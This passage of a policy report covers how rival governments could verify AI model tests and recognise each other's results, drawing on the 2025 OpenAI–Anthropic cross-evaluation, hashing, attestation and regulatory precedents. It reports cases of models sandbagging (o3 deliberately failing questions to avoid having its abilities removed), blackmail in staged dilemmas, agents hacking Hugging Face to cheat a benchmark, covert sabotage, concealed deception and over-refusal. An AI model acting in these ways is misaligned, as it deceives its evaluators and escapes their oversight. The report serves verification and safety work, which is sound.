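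## Testing closed models and proving which model was tested

A government that receives a rival's test results for a closed model cannot repeat the tests, but it can ask for evidence that the testing was honest and that customers are getting the same model the testers evaluated.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The closest precedent for rival powers testing each other's closed models involved two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In June and early July 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own.

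Both companies had modest access: they used the programming interface (API) available to outside customers to test models already on sale. Each relaxed some filters outside the model that would have interrupted the tests, but the refusals its models had learned in training stayed in place. Anthropic could not run tests that require reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI's report quotes reasoning from Anthropic's Opus 4.

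Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It mainly used a version of Opus 4, trained to help with any request, to play users in invented situations. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

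GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and planning attacks, often after a simple request, when their instructions encouraged them to comply. o3 was more careful, but it wrongly refused requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate set of staged dilemmas, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's models put their operator's instructions before a user's, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts, or schemed. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on keeping a password secret. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made fewer false statements than o3 but also gave fewer correct answers. To test for scheming, OpenAI used 13 simulated tasks that it had designed with Apollo Research, a testing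 organisation, and ran each 100 times. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

### What the companies learned

Both companies found problems with their own tests. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, so the setting was unfamiliar to OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. The software also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have held back o3 and o4-mini in particular.

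One of the most alarming results came from a test of whether a model can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well each model could work with Anthropic's software. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that Claude was far better at sabotage.

OpenAI's automatic grader made mistakes in the other direction. Based on its scores for answers to 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, the Claude models seemed slightly easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. Staff read a large selection of the supposed failures and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader marking polite redirections as harmful answers.

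The companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of such misunderstandings. After the exercise, OpenAI wanted more standard testing software and thought government institutes could help with it. It also took Anthropic's findings as outside confirmation that its reasoning models were its most robust. Anthropic welcomed the precedent but expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing, because they take so much organising. It thought publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers.

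### The second exchange

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to a further exchange that year. They and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, according to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

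Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described ongoing negotiations. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relayed a podcast's summary that the companies had reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal. No public account explains why they dropped it.

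Ehsan suggests that the companies may have feared exposing trade secrets, giving a rival outputs it could use to train its own models, or creating evidence against themselves. A company that released a model after a competitor had warned it in writing would be easier to sue if something went wrong. These explanations are plausible, but they are Ehsan's inferences.

Competition law is another possible obstacle. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from testing together. However, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. That makes competition law a less likely obstacle,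 at least for OpenAI.

### What carries over to states

Two governments could copy some of this directly by asking developers to relax external filters for a test and by exchanging draft findings so that each side can point out mistakes. They would also face the same problem with written warnings. If Beijing warned Washington about an American model and the company released it anyway, American officials would have to explain why they had ignored the warning.

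The differences are larger. OpenAI and Anthropic tested models that customers were already using, so no result could delay a release. American courts could enforce a contract between the two companies, but no court could enforce one between Washington and Beijing. Either company could also open an ordinary account to see what the other was selling. Chinese testers could not count on that, since Washington has restricted foreign access to at least one leading model. Neither company dropped any of its own tests because of what the other found.

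The American and British institutes' testing of OpenAI's o1 is a closer precedent in one respect. According to NIST, OpenAI received their findings before it released the model, so a bad result could in principle have delayed the release. But both institutes had access to o1 themselves, and a rival that received only a written result would know much less.

### What a foreign recipient would need to know

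A recipient like this would have six main questions. The table separates checks that testers could use on the largest models today from those that are still research proposals or have worked only on small systems.

| Question | Usable now, if the developer cooperates | Unproven at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model that customers received? | Signed records; comparing the model's answers before and after release | Secure hardware in every server that runs the model |
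| Were its safeguards the same? | Signed settings; repeating harmful requests after release | Secure hardware that also covers filters and routing |
| Has the developer updated it? | A log of changes; repeated comparisons | Outside monitoring of all important changes |
| Did the company use it internally before the test? | Staff interviews; samples of internal logs | Full accounting of computing power |
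| Did the developer or the model underperform on purpose? | Disguised tests; extra training; reading the model's reasoning | Reliable detection from the model's internal workings |
| Did the tester try hard enough? | Full records of effort; trying the recipient's methods | No known proof |

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, shows how far current practice is from what rivals would want. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system through an API and mostly take the company's word for the rest. Such audits were already possible, at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. The next level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors also interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests, but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

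Only the top level is meant to expose a determined cheat, and the paper suggests that governments may need it to verify cooperation between the United States and China. The paper called this level infeasible at the time but estimated, with uncertainty, that it could become feasible in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

Hashes, which let two teams confirm that they have downloaded the same open-weight model, can also help with a closed one. During the test, the developer computes a hash of the model's weights while the tester watches. The developer then signs a record of the hash, the date and the settings with a private digital key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it. On release, the developer hashes the files on the servers its customers use and signs a second record. The recipient compares the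 two hashes.

This method works for a model of any size. Its weak point is the second record. The signature proves who made the claim, but the recipient can't check whether the claim is true because they can't see which files the developer hashed.

Attestation by secure hardware is supposed to remove that weakness. As in an enclave test, the chip signs a hash of the software it is running. Here the software would also hash the weights as it loaded them, and the chip would sign that hash too, along with a fresh random number from the recipient to prevent the developer from reusing an old reply. The recipient would check the signature, then compare the hashes with those from the test.

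Google DeepMind's August trials used hardware of this kind on a single chip, but a leading model runs on many connected chips in several data centres. The recipient would need attestation from every server that handles customer requests and from the software that routes each question to a model.

Comparing the models' behaviour takes fewer resources. The tester asks the model a set of ordinary questions many times and records how often it gives each answer. After release, the recipient asks the public version the same questions. Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and a substitute does so 50% of the time. About 400 answers from each model would reveal the difference roughly four times out of five. Using several hundred questions would require far fewer answers to each one.

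*Frontier AI Auditing* includes such statistical signatures in its second level. They should reveal if a completely different model has been swapped in, but they might miss a little extra training that added one dangerous skill and left ordinary answers almost unchanged. A developer that recognised the test questions could also send them to the tested model and everything else to another. The recipient should therefore keep some questions secret and mix them with normal use.

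### Safeguards, updates and earlier use

Two services can run the same weights but pose different risks. A developer might lower the threshold at which a filter blocks an answer, give the model a new tool, or send some customers to a different model. None of these changes would alter the hash of the weights, so the signed record has to cover the settings too.

The recipient also needs to know which safeguards were on during the test. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some filters for their 2025 tests, so the results are better evidence about the models than about products such as ChatGPT. To check the safeguards after release, the recipient could send the public version a sample of the harmful requests from the test and compare its refusal rate with the rate in the test.

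Results also become outdated quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, about three weeks before the two companies published their findings on its older models. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for findings to lapse automatically when the system changes in a way that matters. The developer could record changes in a signed log in which every entry contains a hash of the previous one. If the developer altered an old entry, the hashes would stop matching, and a recipient who had kept the latest hash would notice. The log would not reveal a change that the developer never recorded, but repeating the behavioural comparison at random times might.

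A company may use a model internally for months before testing it for release. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, internal OpenAI agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, which their developers had not intended. A model can therefore do serious damage before any customer has it. Auditors can ask when staff first used the model and what permissions it had, then compare the answers with a random sample of logs.

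To find undisclosed uses of the company's computing power, auditors would need to add up the hours its chips ran and subtract the hours its records attribute to training, testing and customer service. If 100,000 chips ran for 30 days, the total would be 72 million chip-hours. If the records accounted for 65 million, the company would have to explain the other 7 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this as difficult to do well and expects auditors at its lower levels to take the company's claims about its computing use on trust.

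### Checking how the test was run

Repeating a random sample of tests can show whether the tester reported its results truthfully. The tester first commits to the full list of results by sending the recipient a hash of it. The two governments must then choose the sample so that neither controls the choice. Each picks a long secret number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, the governments reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the tests. The tester runs these again while someone the recipient trusts watches.

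If 50 of 1,000 results were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only ten were false, the chance would fall to about 46%. A different outcome on a single rerun would not prove that anybody had lied, so the tester should repeat each selected test several times.

This method works on frontier models today if the developer gives outsiders access, as some have begun to do. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may receive source code, training data and versions of models from different stages of training, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will also see some unreleased models.

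But OpenAI chose these evaluators, and companies have been reluctant to let outsiders publish freely. As recently as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what evaluators working inside their offices could publish, according to sources cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies also considered having staff watch the evaluators and barring them from working at two laboratories at once.

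Anthropic disputed part of this account. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major cuts. A foreign recipient should insist on at least that disclosure. Without it, Chinese officials could not tell a clean report from one whose worst findings had been removed.

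The same approach could work for a rival's testers under much tighter supervision. The host would put the model on isolated machines and let the visitors choose the questions. The host's staff would operate the machines, and the visitors would leave with only the scores. This would limit what the host revealed, but the visitors would still need signed records or attestation to know which model they had tested.

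Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make the visit unnecessary. These are mathematical proofs that show a claim is true without revealing anything else. The developer would publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. Both sides would agree on the questions and a program for scoring the answers. The developer would run the test and produce a proof that the committed weights, given those questions, led to the reported score. The recipient could check the proof without seeing the weights or the answers.

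Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the test, and no leading developer is known to have done it for a frontier model. The proof would also show only that the calculation was correct, so the recipient would still have to find out whether customers received the same weights and whether the test questions were any good.

### When the developer or the model holds back

Even if all of these checks succeed, the score could still be too low because of sandbagging. A developer might train a model to fail questions that look like government tests, or supply a weak version and strengthen it afterwards. The model might also underperform without anybody telling it to.

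OpenAI's report includes an example in which researchers told its o3 model that it was being tested and suggested that a high score would result in training to remove its abilities. In its reasoning, o3 planned to get exactly half the answers right and marked some questions as "purposely wrong". The researchers designed the scenario to elicit this behavior and describe such reasoning as highly atypical, so the example does not show how often o3 would do this elsewhere. But a tester who received only the answers would have reported a score of about 50% in good faith.

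Evaluation awareness can distort results even when a model isn't trying to protect itself. In one of OpenAI's password tests, Sonnet 4 suspected that its instructions were part of a role-play or a trick. It resisted the attack, but it also ignored what its operator had told it to say. The test showed how Sonnet 4 behaves when it suspects a trick, which may not be how it behaves in ordinary use.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that newer models can make much more use of knowing they are being tested. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity benchmark by cheating. An agent that can work out how a test is scored, and will break the rules to change the result, could presumably also lower its score if it had a reason to.

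Reading a model's reasoning helps testers detect deception more in some models than in others. o3 usually said openly in its reasoning that it planned to lie. Opus 4 often seemed to avoid words connected with deception while deceiving people, so a search for such words would have missed these cases. Outside testers may not see the reasoning at all, as Anthropic found in 2025.

Testers can also disguise a test as ordinary work and compare the model's score with its score on an openly labelled version. A large gap would suggest that the model treats tests differently. Another method is to train the model briefly on correct answers to similar questions. A model that has been hiding an ability may improve suddenly, while one that lacks it should improve more slowly. This training requires permission to modify the model, which API access seldom includes. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that auditors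 could look for sandbagging in the model's internal workings.

No method can yet show that a model is not sandbagging, so a recipient should give more weight to a success on a capability test than to a failure. A model that breaks into a test network has that ability whether or not it knew about the test, but one that fails may have been holding back. Results about behaviour are harder to interpret, whether good or bad. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, and an artificial scenario may provoke behaviour, such as blackmail, that would hardly ever occur in real use.

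### Whether the tester tried hard enough

Records, attestation and repeated samples cannot show that a tester made a serious effort. If a tester wrote poor prompts and got a low score, repeating the test would produce the same low score. This can happen without bad faith. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers were experts with a strong commercial reason to find faults in OpenAI's models, yet they used software that made those models look less capable than they were. They also left out o3-pro, a flagship OpenAI model, because their software did not work well with it.

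The developer usually knows best how to get its own model to perform at its full ability, but it gains from a low score on a dangerous ability, so a recipient can't simply rely on its advice. The recipient can ask how many hours the tester spent, which methods it tried, and how much each one raised the score. It can also compare the tester's results with its own on an open-weight model that both sides have tested. If CAISI's methods produced scores on that model as high as the best Chinese methods did, Beijing would have some reason to trust CAISI's effort on a closed one.

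Beijing could also send CAISI several of its own harmless prompting methods to try on the closed model. CAISI would report only whether any of them raised the score. A large increase would mean the original result was too low, and CAISI would have to repeat the test before Beijing could rely on the result.

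## Accepting another state's results

If Chinese testers believed an American result, the Chinese government would still have to decide what to do with it. "Recognition" can mean three things. A government can accept another state's data and draw its own conclusions. It can accept the findings of laboratories that the other state has approved. Or it can accept the other state's approval in place of its own, because it considers that state's rules and regulators good enough. Governments have tried all three for ordinary products, and the United States and China have an agreement of the last kind for aircraft.

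### Accepting data: chemicals

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in ten countries has to show each country's regulator how toxic the pesticide is. If every regulator insisted on its own tests, laboratories would repeat the same animal experiments ten times. On 12 May 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a binding rule to prevent this. The *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires members to accept safety data from each other's laboratories if those laboratories followed two sets of OECD rules.

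One set, the test guidelines, now covers over 160 methods for testing, for example, how a chemical affects health or breaks down in the environment. The other, the principles of good laboratory practice, covers how a laboratory organises its work. A named study director signs a written plan and is responsible for the whole study. Staff who aren't running the study check that it follows the rules. The laboratory keeps its original records and distinguishes intended changes to the plan from accidental departures.

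The OECD's duty to accept data covers only the study itself. Each government still decides which tests to require and how to interpret the results, so one regulator could ban a chemical and another could allow it based on the same study.

The 1981 rule did not settle how a government would know that a foreign laboratory had followed the principles. In 1989 OECD members agreed to inspect laboratories and audit studies. They also limited the duty of acceptance to countries that had set up authorities to carry out these checks, according to the Government of Canada.

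All 38 OECD members and seven other countries now accept each other's tests, according to the OECD. The seven include India, Singapore and South Africa, but not China. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

If Washington accepted Chinese data in this sense, it would trust a Chinese laboratory's count of how many hacking tasks a model had solved, but decide for itself whether the number was alarming. That would suit two governments that have not agreed on what counts as a major risk.

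### Accepting approved laboratories: computer security

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, databases and smart cards. A laboratory tests the product, and a national body reviews the work and issues a certificate. Governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept each other's certificates. The present arrangement dates from September 2014 and replaced one from May 2000, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by the German cybersecurity agency BSI.

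The arrangement covers only some of the seven levels of testing. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that members recognise certificates up to level 2. They recognise certificates at levels 3 and 4 only if the product meets a shared profile, a set of requirements and tests that an international group of specialists has written for that type of product. Without such a profile, a certificate at level 3 or above counts as level 2. In August 2022, for example, the Dutch scheme certified a Huawei database at level 4. The public list shows no shared profile for it, so other members would presumably treat it as level 2.

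The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* ties recognition to a common level that members can achieve, with comparable and reproducible results. At higher levels, results depend more on the laboratory's skill at attacking the product, which a foreign government can't easily judge. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI have the same problem. A similar limit on recognition for AI might cover simple automated tests and exclude any that depend on the tester's ingenuity.

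Common Criteria's *News and Events* counted 36 participants in August 2025, and China is not one of them. According to atsec's *Update on the IT security standards in China*, China's national version of the standard is identical to the international one, so the standard itself does not seem to be the obstacle to its participation.

Chinese companies use the arrangement anyway, through other countries. Spain and the Netherlands have certified Huawei products. A laboratory in Shanghai is accredited to do the testing, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *Shanghai IT laboratory receives ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation*, and the laboratory's parent company tests products for Spanish certificates, which other members recognise. Engineers in Shanghai could therefore test a Chinese product, and the United States would recognise the certificate because Spain had issued it. Singapore might do something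 similar for AI by reviewing Chinese and American tests and issuing findings under its own name.

A recognised certificate does not oblige anyone to buy the product. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's telecommunications equipment, whatever certificates it had.

Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, partly because few companies wanted them, but it still recognises other members' certificates. A country can rely on certificates from its allies in this way, but hardly on certificates from a rival.

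### Accepting approvals: aircraft

The United States and China signed the *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety* in Washington on 20 October 2005. It required the US Federal Aviation Administration and the Civil Aviation Administration of China to assess each other's systems in six areas, including aircraft design, maintenance and flight simulators. If the regulators found their systems in one area "sufficiently equivalent or compatible", they would write procedures for accepting each other's findings there, because the agreement did not recognise any approvals by itself.

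The U.S.-China procedures for aircraft design and production took 12 years. *U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation* (Lynch, October 2017) reported that the new document followed through on a commitment made in 2005.

Under the FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017), a finding by the American or Chinese regulator has the same validity as if the other had made it. The two countries' rules do not have to be identical, because each regulator is mainly accepting the other's competence. When an American manufacturer wants to sell an aircraft in China, the FAA certifies that the aircraft meets China's requirements. If the regulators disagree about what a Chinese rule means, the Chinese interpretation prevails.

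How much the importing regulator relies on the other depends on the product. It accepts minor design changes and many replacement parts automatically. For some larger changes, it issues its own approval within 35 working days without a technical review. It may examine the first product of a given type in full. It gives later products a limited review if they involve any of 15 "safety elements", such as a new use of existing technology, a significant design change, or a known problem with similar aircraft in service.

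One of the 15 is a list of subjects on which a regulator is not yet ready to rely on the other. The FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (30 November 2017) shows how little the FAA was ready to leave to China. It lists any technology new to the FAA and, for airliners, all the rules on flight performance and wiring and most of those on design, engines and equipment. For helicopters, engines and propellers, the FAA said it would fully review the first Chinese application.

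The list can change with experience. To have a subject removed, CAAC must provide evidence that the FAA is finding few gaps in CAAC's work. If gaps persist, subjects can be added. AI testers could copy this by agreeing to recognise each other's results in principle, listing nearly every test as an exception, and removing exceptions as their results converged.

The FAA and CAAC also agreed to keep checking each other by auditing samples of past approvals and reporting major changes in their own laws, structure, key staff or training. Under a similar rule, CAISI would have had to notify Beijing of leadership changes several times this year.

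### Three disputes

The ARJ21, a regional jet made by the state-owned company COMAC, was the first jet airliner that China certified under its modern rules, which resemble American ones. While China's aviation regulator, CAAC, was certifying the jet, the FAA ran what it calls a shadow certification, which assesses the regulator rather than the aircraft. The FAA watches a foreign regulator apply its own rules, then decides whether the United States could enter into an agreement with it (FAA, 2018).

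CAAC certified the ARJ21 in December 2014, and it entered service in China in 2016, but the FAA never certified it. The FAA has said little in public about what its observers found, but its 2017 list suggests that the findings did not persuade it to rely on CAAC for airliners. The FAA did certify the Y-12F, a small Chinese propeller aircraft, in February 2016, and its list of reservations about aircraft of that class is much shorter. So several years of observation produced some trust, but only for simpler aircraft.

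In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, China was the side with doubts. On 10 March 2019 a MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The next day China's regulator, the CAAC, became the first national regulator to ground the aircraft, noting that both planes were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The FAA, which had certified the MAX, said that day that the aircraft was still airworthy, then grounded it on 13 March, citing new evidence.

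CAAC was right to ground the 737 MAX. Investigators found that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down before both crashes, and a congressional inquiry criticised the FAA for delegating too much of the certification to Boeing. In 2017 the FAA and CAAC had agreed to accept findings made through each other's delegation systems as if the regulators had made them directly. AI testing has the same weakness, because developers do most of it themselves. If Beijing accepted American results without checking who produced them, it might be relying on OpenAI's assessment of its own model.

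China did not clear the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again until December 2021, a year after the FAA did. It had asked for design changes, but relations with Washington were also poor, and outsiders could not easily tell how much of the delay was about safety. A right to refuse another state's results is essential, but governments can also use it for political ends.

The medical case concerns sintilimab, a cancer drug that the Chinese company Innovent developed with the American company Eli Lilly. The companies asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve it for lung cancer, relying on a trial of 397 patients, all in China. American rules allow the FDA to approve a drug on foreign data alone if the data apply to American patients and medical practice, competent researchers ran the trial, and the FDA can check the data, by inspection if necessary.

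On 10 February 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run another trial before approval to show that the results applied to American patients. In March the FDA declined to approve sintilimab. Its reviewers objected that the patients all came from one country and that the trial had compared the drug with chemotherapy alone, when many American patients would already receive a similar immunotherapy with their chemotherapy. The trial was also designed mainly to measure how long patients went before their cancer grew, whereas the FDA wanted to know whether they lived as long as they would on the existing treatment.

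The FDA did not need to doubt the Chinese data to reach this decision, because accurate data can still fail to answer a regulator's question. The same could easily happen with AI. A Chinese laboratory might correctly report that a model helps novices more than a search engine does, while American officials want to know whether it helps novices more than the models they can already download.

The FDA did accept some evidence from China. In October 2023 it approved another Chinese drug, toripalimab, for a rare cancer that had no approved treatment in the United States. One of the main trials included patients in Taiwan and Singapore as well as mainland China.

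### What AI testing lacks

These schemes relied on conditions that AI testing meets only in part.

| Condition | In the existing schemes | In AI testing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A settled standard | Over 160 chemical test guidelines; one text for computer security | Shared guidance from the Network, without China, covering only automated tests of language models |
| Inspected laboratories | Government inspections, audits and accreditation | No routine inspections or accreditation for tests of dangerous abilities |
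| Repeatable tests | Recognition limited to the kinds of tests that laboratories can reproduce | Possible on open-weight models, but American and Chinese scores for the same model differ by 5 to 12 points |
| A stable product | A chemical stays the same; regulators review significant changes to aircraft | Open weights stay the same, but developers can change closed models at any time |
| A right to refuse | Each government interprets the data or runs its own review | Easy to write into an agreement, but no American agency can stop a domestic release |

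A settled standard can still change. The OECD has amended its test guidelines almost every year, and in September 2016 it corrected errors in ten of them. AI testers should expect mistakes too. Their tests can also become outdated much sooner, since models may master a set of hacking puzzles within a year or two, while a chemical test can remain useful for decades.

Inspection is the largest gap. Laboratories usually prove their competence through accreditation, in which an outside body checks their staff, equipment and records against the ISO/IEC 17025 standard and approves them for particular tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with different tiers and specialties, and a supervisory body that could withdraw accreditation. Neither existed when the paper appeared in January 2026.

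Both countries already have accreditation bodies that belong to an international recognition arrangement, but an accreditor needs an agreed test method to inspect against. The United States also has a conflict of interest, because the government's laboratory accreditation programme and CAISI are both part of NIST. China would probably want a foreign assessor on the team inspecting CAISI, and the United States would want the same for inspections in Shanghai.

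### A sample clause

The clause below shows what a first, very limited agreement could look like. Neither government has proposed it.

1. **Test.** Each side accepts the other's results on one agreed set of 200 public hacking tasks, which a program scores automatically. It accepts the score and the logs, and decides for itself what they mean.
2. **Models.** The clause covers open-weight models from developers in either country. The tester identifies each model by the hashes of its files. A version that somebody has trained further counts as a new model.
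3. **Laboratories.** Each side names one laboratory. Acceptance begins after the two laboratories have tested four models in parallel and their scores have differed by no more than ten percentage points each time.
4. **Checks.** The receiving side reruns at least 40 of the 200 tasks for every result, and may rerun them all. Each laboratory also admits a foreign assessor once a year.
5. **Duration.** A result is valid for six months.
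6. **Retests.** A result lapses early if a new method raises the model's score by more than ten points, if more than ten tasks turn out to be faulty, or if the model is involved in a serious incident. If a laboratory changes its director or its testing software, the other side may ask for a new parallel test.
7. **Refusal.** Either side may reject a result at once, but must give written reasons within ten working days. The heads of the two laboratories try to settle the dispute before passing it to the leaders of the AI dialogue.
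8. **Other laws.** Either government may restrict any model under its own laws, whatever the result.
9. **Withdrawal.** Either side may leave on 60 days' written notice. Earlier results remain valid until they expire.

The clause's withdrawal period comes from the FAA's aviation agreement with China. The clause also separates test data from the decision based on it, as the OECD does, and uses only tests that both sides can reproduce, as the Common Criteria does.

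The six-month limit is much shorter than the five years that Common Criteria certificates normally last. A five-year AI certificate issued in November 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would be valid until November 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Even results for a model with published weights need an expiry date, because people learn to get more out of the same weights with better prompts and tools.

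The limit of ten percentage points allows for chance. Suppose two equally good laboratories get different outcomes on 56 of the 200 tasks, as the teams in Washington and Shanghai did in the invented example earlier. Their scores would differ by more than ten points about 0.8% of the time, and they would fail at least one of the four trials about 3% of the time. If one laboratory's methods were really 12 points weaker, it would pass all four trials less than 1% of the time. A limit of five points would be too strict, because equally good laboratories would fail at least one trial more often than not.

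This clause would save almost no money, because either government could easily afford to run such tests itself. Recognition would save more on trials with human novices and long attacks on realistic networks, but those are also the hardest tests to standardise, and so for now the hardest to recognise. The clause would mainly let both sides practise accepting results, and rejecting them without ending the arrangement, before they try tests that are expensive to repeat.

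### What a recognised result would change

When a regulator accepts a foreign aircraft approval, an airline can fly the aircraft, but the effect of a government accepting a foreign AI test would be less clear.

A Chinese developer does not need the US government's permission to publish an open-weight model, and the voluntary American process excludes these models. Recognising a Chinese test result would therefore not speed up any release in the United States. At most, it could help CAISI decide which models to examine first. If Congress passed the American AI Security Act, a recognised result might shorten the government's 30-day review of covered models.

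China controls model releases, but it would have few American models to decide on because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their closed models in mainland China. The most likely case is a Chinese company that wants to build a public service on an American open-weight model. The Cyberspace Administration could accept CAISI's test result on the model's hacking ability and still run its own tests of political content.

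Recognition designed to open markets would therefore achieve little for either country. The two governments could instead require the receiving government to run its own test within two weeks and report back if a recognised test showed that a model had exceeded an agreed danger level. Good results would create no duty. Neither government would need power over model releases, and the arrangement would rely only on a model's success at dangerous tasks, which is stronger evidence than failure.

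After confirming an alarming result, American officials could warn the companies that host the model and help software makers repair the flaws it exploits. They could also stop government agencies from using the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends putting audit requirements into government purchasing. A government can set conditions on what it buys even when pre-release testing is voluntary.

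## Keeping political support at home

A testing agreement that saves little money will have few determined supporters, so opponents in either country might easily stop it. The table separates rules already in force from proposals and statements, which are not binding but often attract more attention.

| Constraint | Status in early December 2026 | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| US export rules | In force | Sharing some unpublished techniques; working with blacklisted institutes |
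| Wolf Amendment on space | In annual spending laws since 2011 | Bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House science office |
| Chip restrictions in the US defence bill | Pending | Possibly tests that Chinese staff run remotely on advanced American chips |
| Trump's rejection of global AI regulation | Statement | Nothing by itself |
| Chinese laws on secrets, data and espionage | In force | Sending sensitive findings or test logs abroad |
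| Chinese rules on software flaws | In force | Telling CAISI about a newly discovered flaw |
| China's new export list for AI technologies | Proposed, with registration already required | Sharing some testing methods without a licence |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry's rejection of a slowdown | Statement | Nothing by itself |

### American laws on sharing with China

The Commerce Department's export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an American engineer explains a controlled technique to a Chinese colleague in an office in Maryland, the law treats the conversation as an export to China. A deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

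The rules don't cover published information, so testers can freely discuss a public benchmark or an open-weight model. It is less clear whether they can share unpublished methods. Most ordinary technical information can go to China without a licence, but some of what testers know about pathogens or hacking tools may need one. The Atomic Energy Act separately restricts information about nuclear weapons, which would stop the Energy Department's testers from sharing much of what they know.

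CAISI and the office that issues export licences are both part of the Commerce Department, so the administration could quickly clear an exchange between governments. A company or university would have more to fear from a mistake, and its lawyers would probably advise it not to take part without written permission.

The Wolf Amendment shows how Congress can restrict a whole field of cooperation. In 2011 Frank Wolf, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a paragraph to that year's spending law. It forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises the work or NASA certifies that it meets two conditions. The work must not pass on technology or data that matter to national or economic security, and it must not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has linked directly to human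 rights violations. Recent versions also require NASA to consult the FBI and notify Congress 30 days beforehand.

Some contact has survived. When China landed a spacecraft on the far side of the moon in January 2019, NASA arranged for its lunar orbiter to look for dust thrown up by the landing. The two space agencies agreed to present any significant findings at a UN meeting open to other countries.

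But officials have also applied the amendment too broadly. In 2013 a NASA research centre barred Chinese scientists from a conference on planets outside the solar system. Some astronomers announced a boycott, and Wolf told NASA that his amendment covered official bilateral dealings, not individuals at an international meeting. NASA then reversed the ban. A junior NIST official unsure whether he could email a Shanghai laboratory might be just as cautious.

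The amendment also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios runs. If the CAISI officials due to move to the White House joined that office, they would presumably need certification before doing bilateral work with Chinese testers. Congress could easily restrict CAISI itself too, because the same annual bill funds NASA and NIST, and legislators would only have to add a name to an existing paragraph.

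A president might ignore such a ban. In May 2011, a few weeks after the first version became law, President Obama's science adviser met Chinese officials anyway. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not control the President's diplomacy this way. Congress's auditors concluded that his office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. The Justice Department's argument may be enough for a dinner or a summit, but a testing programme needs staff and money for years.

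### Bills, agencies and the President

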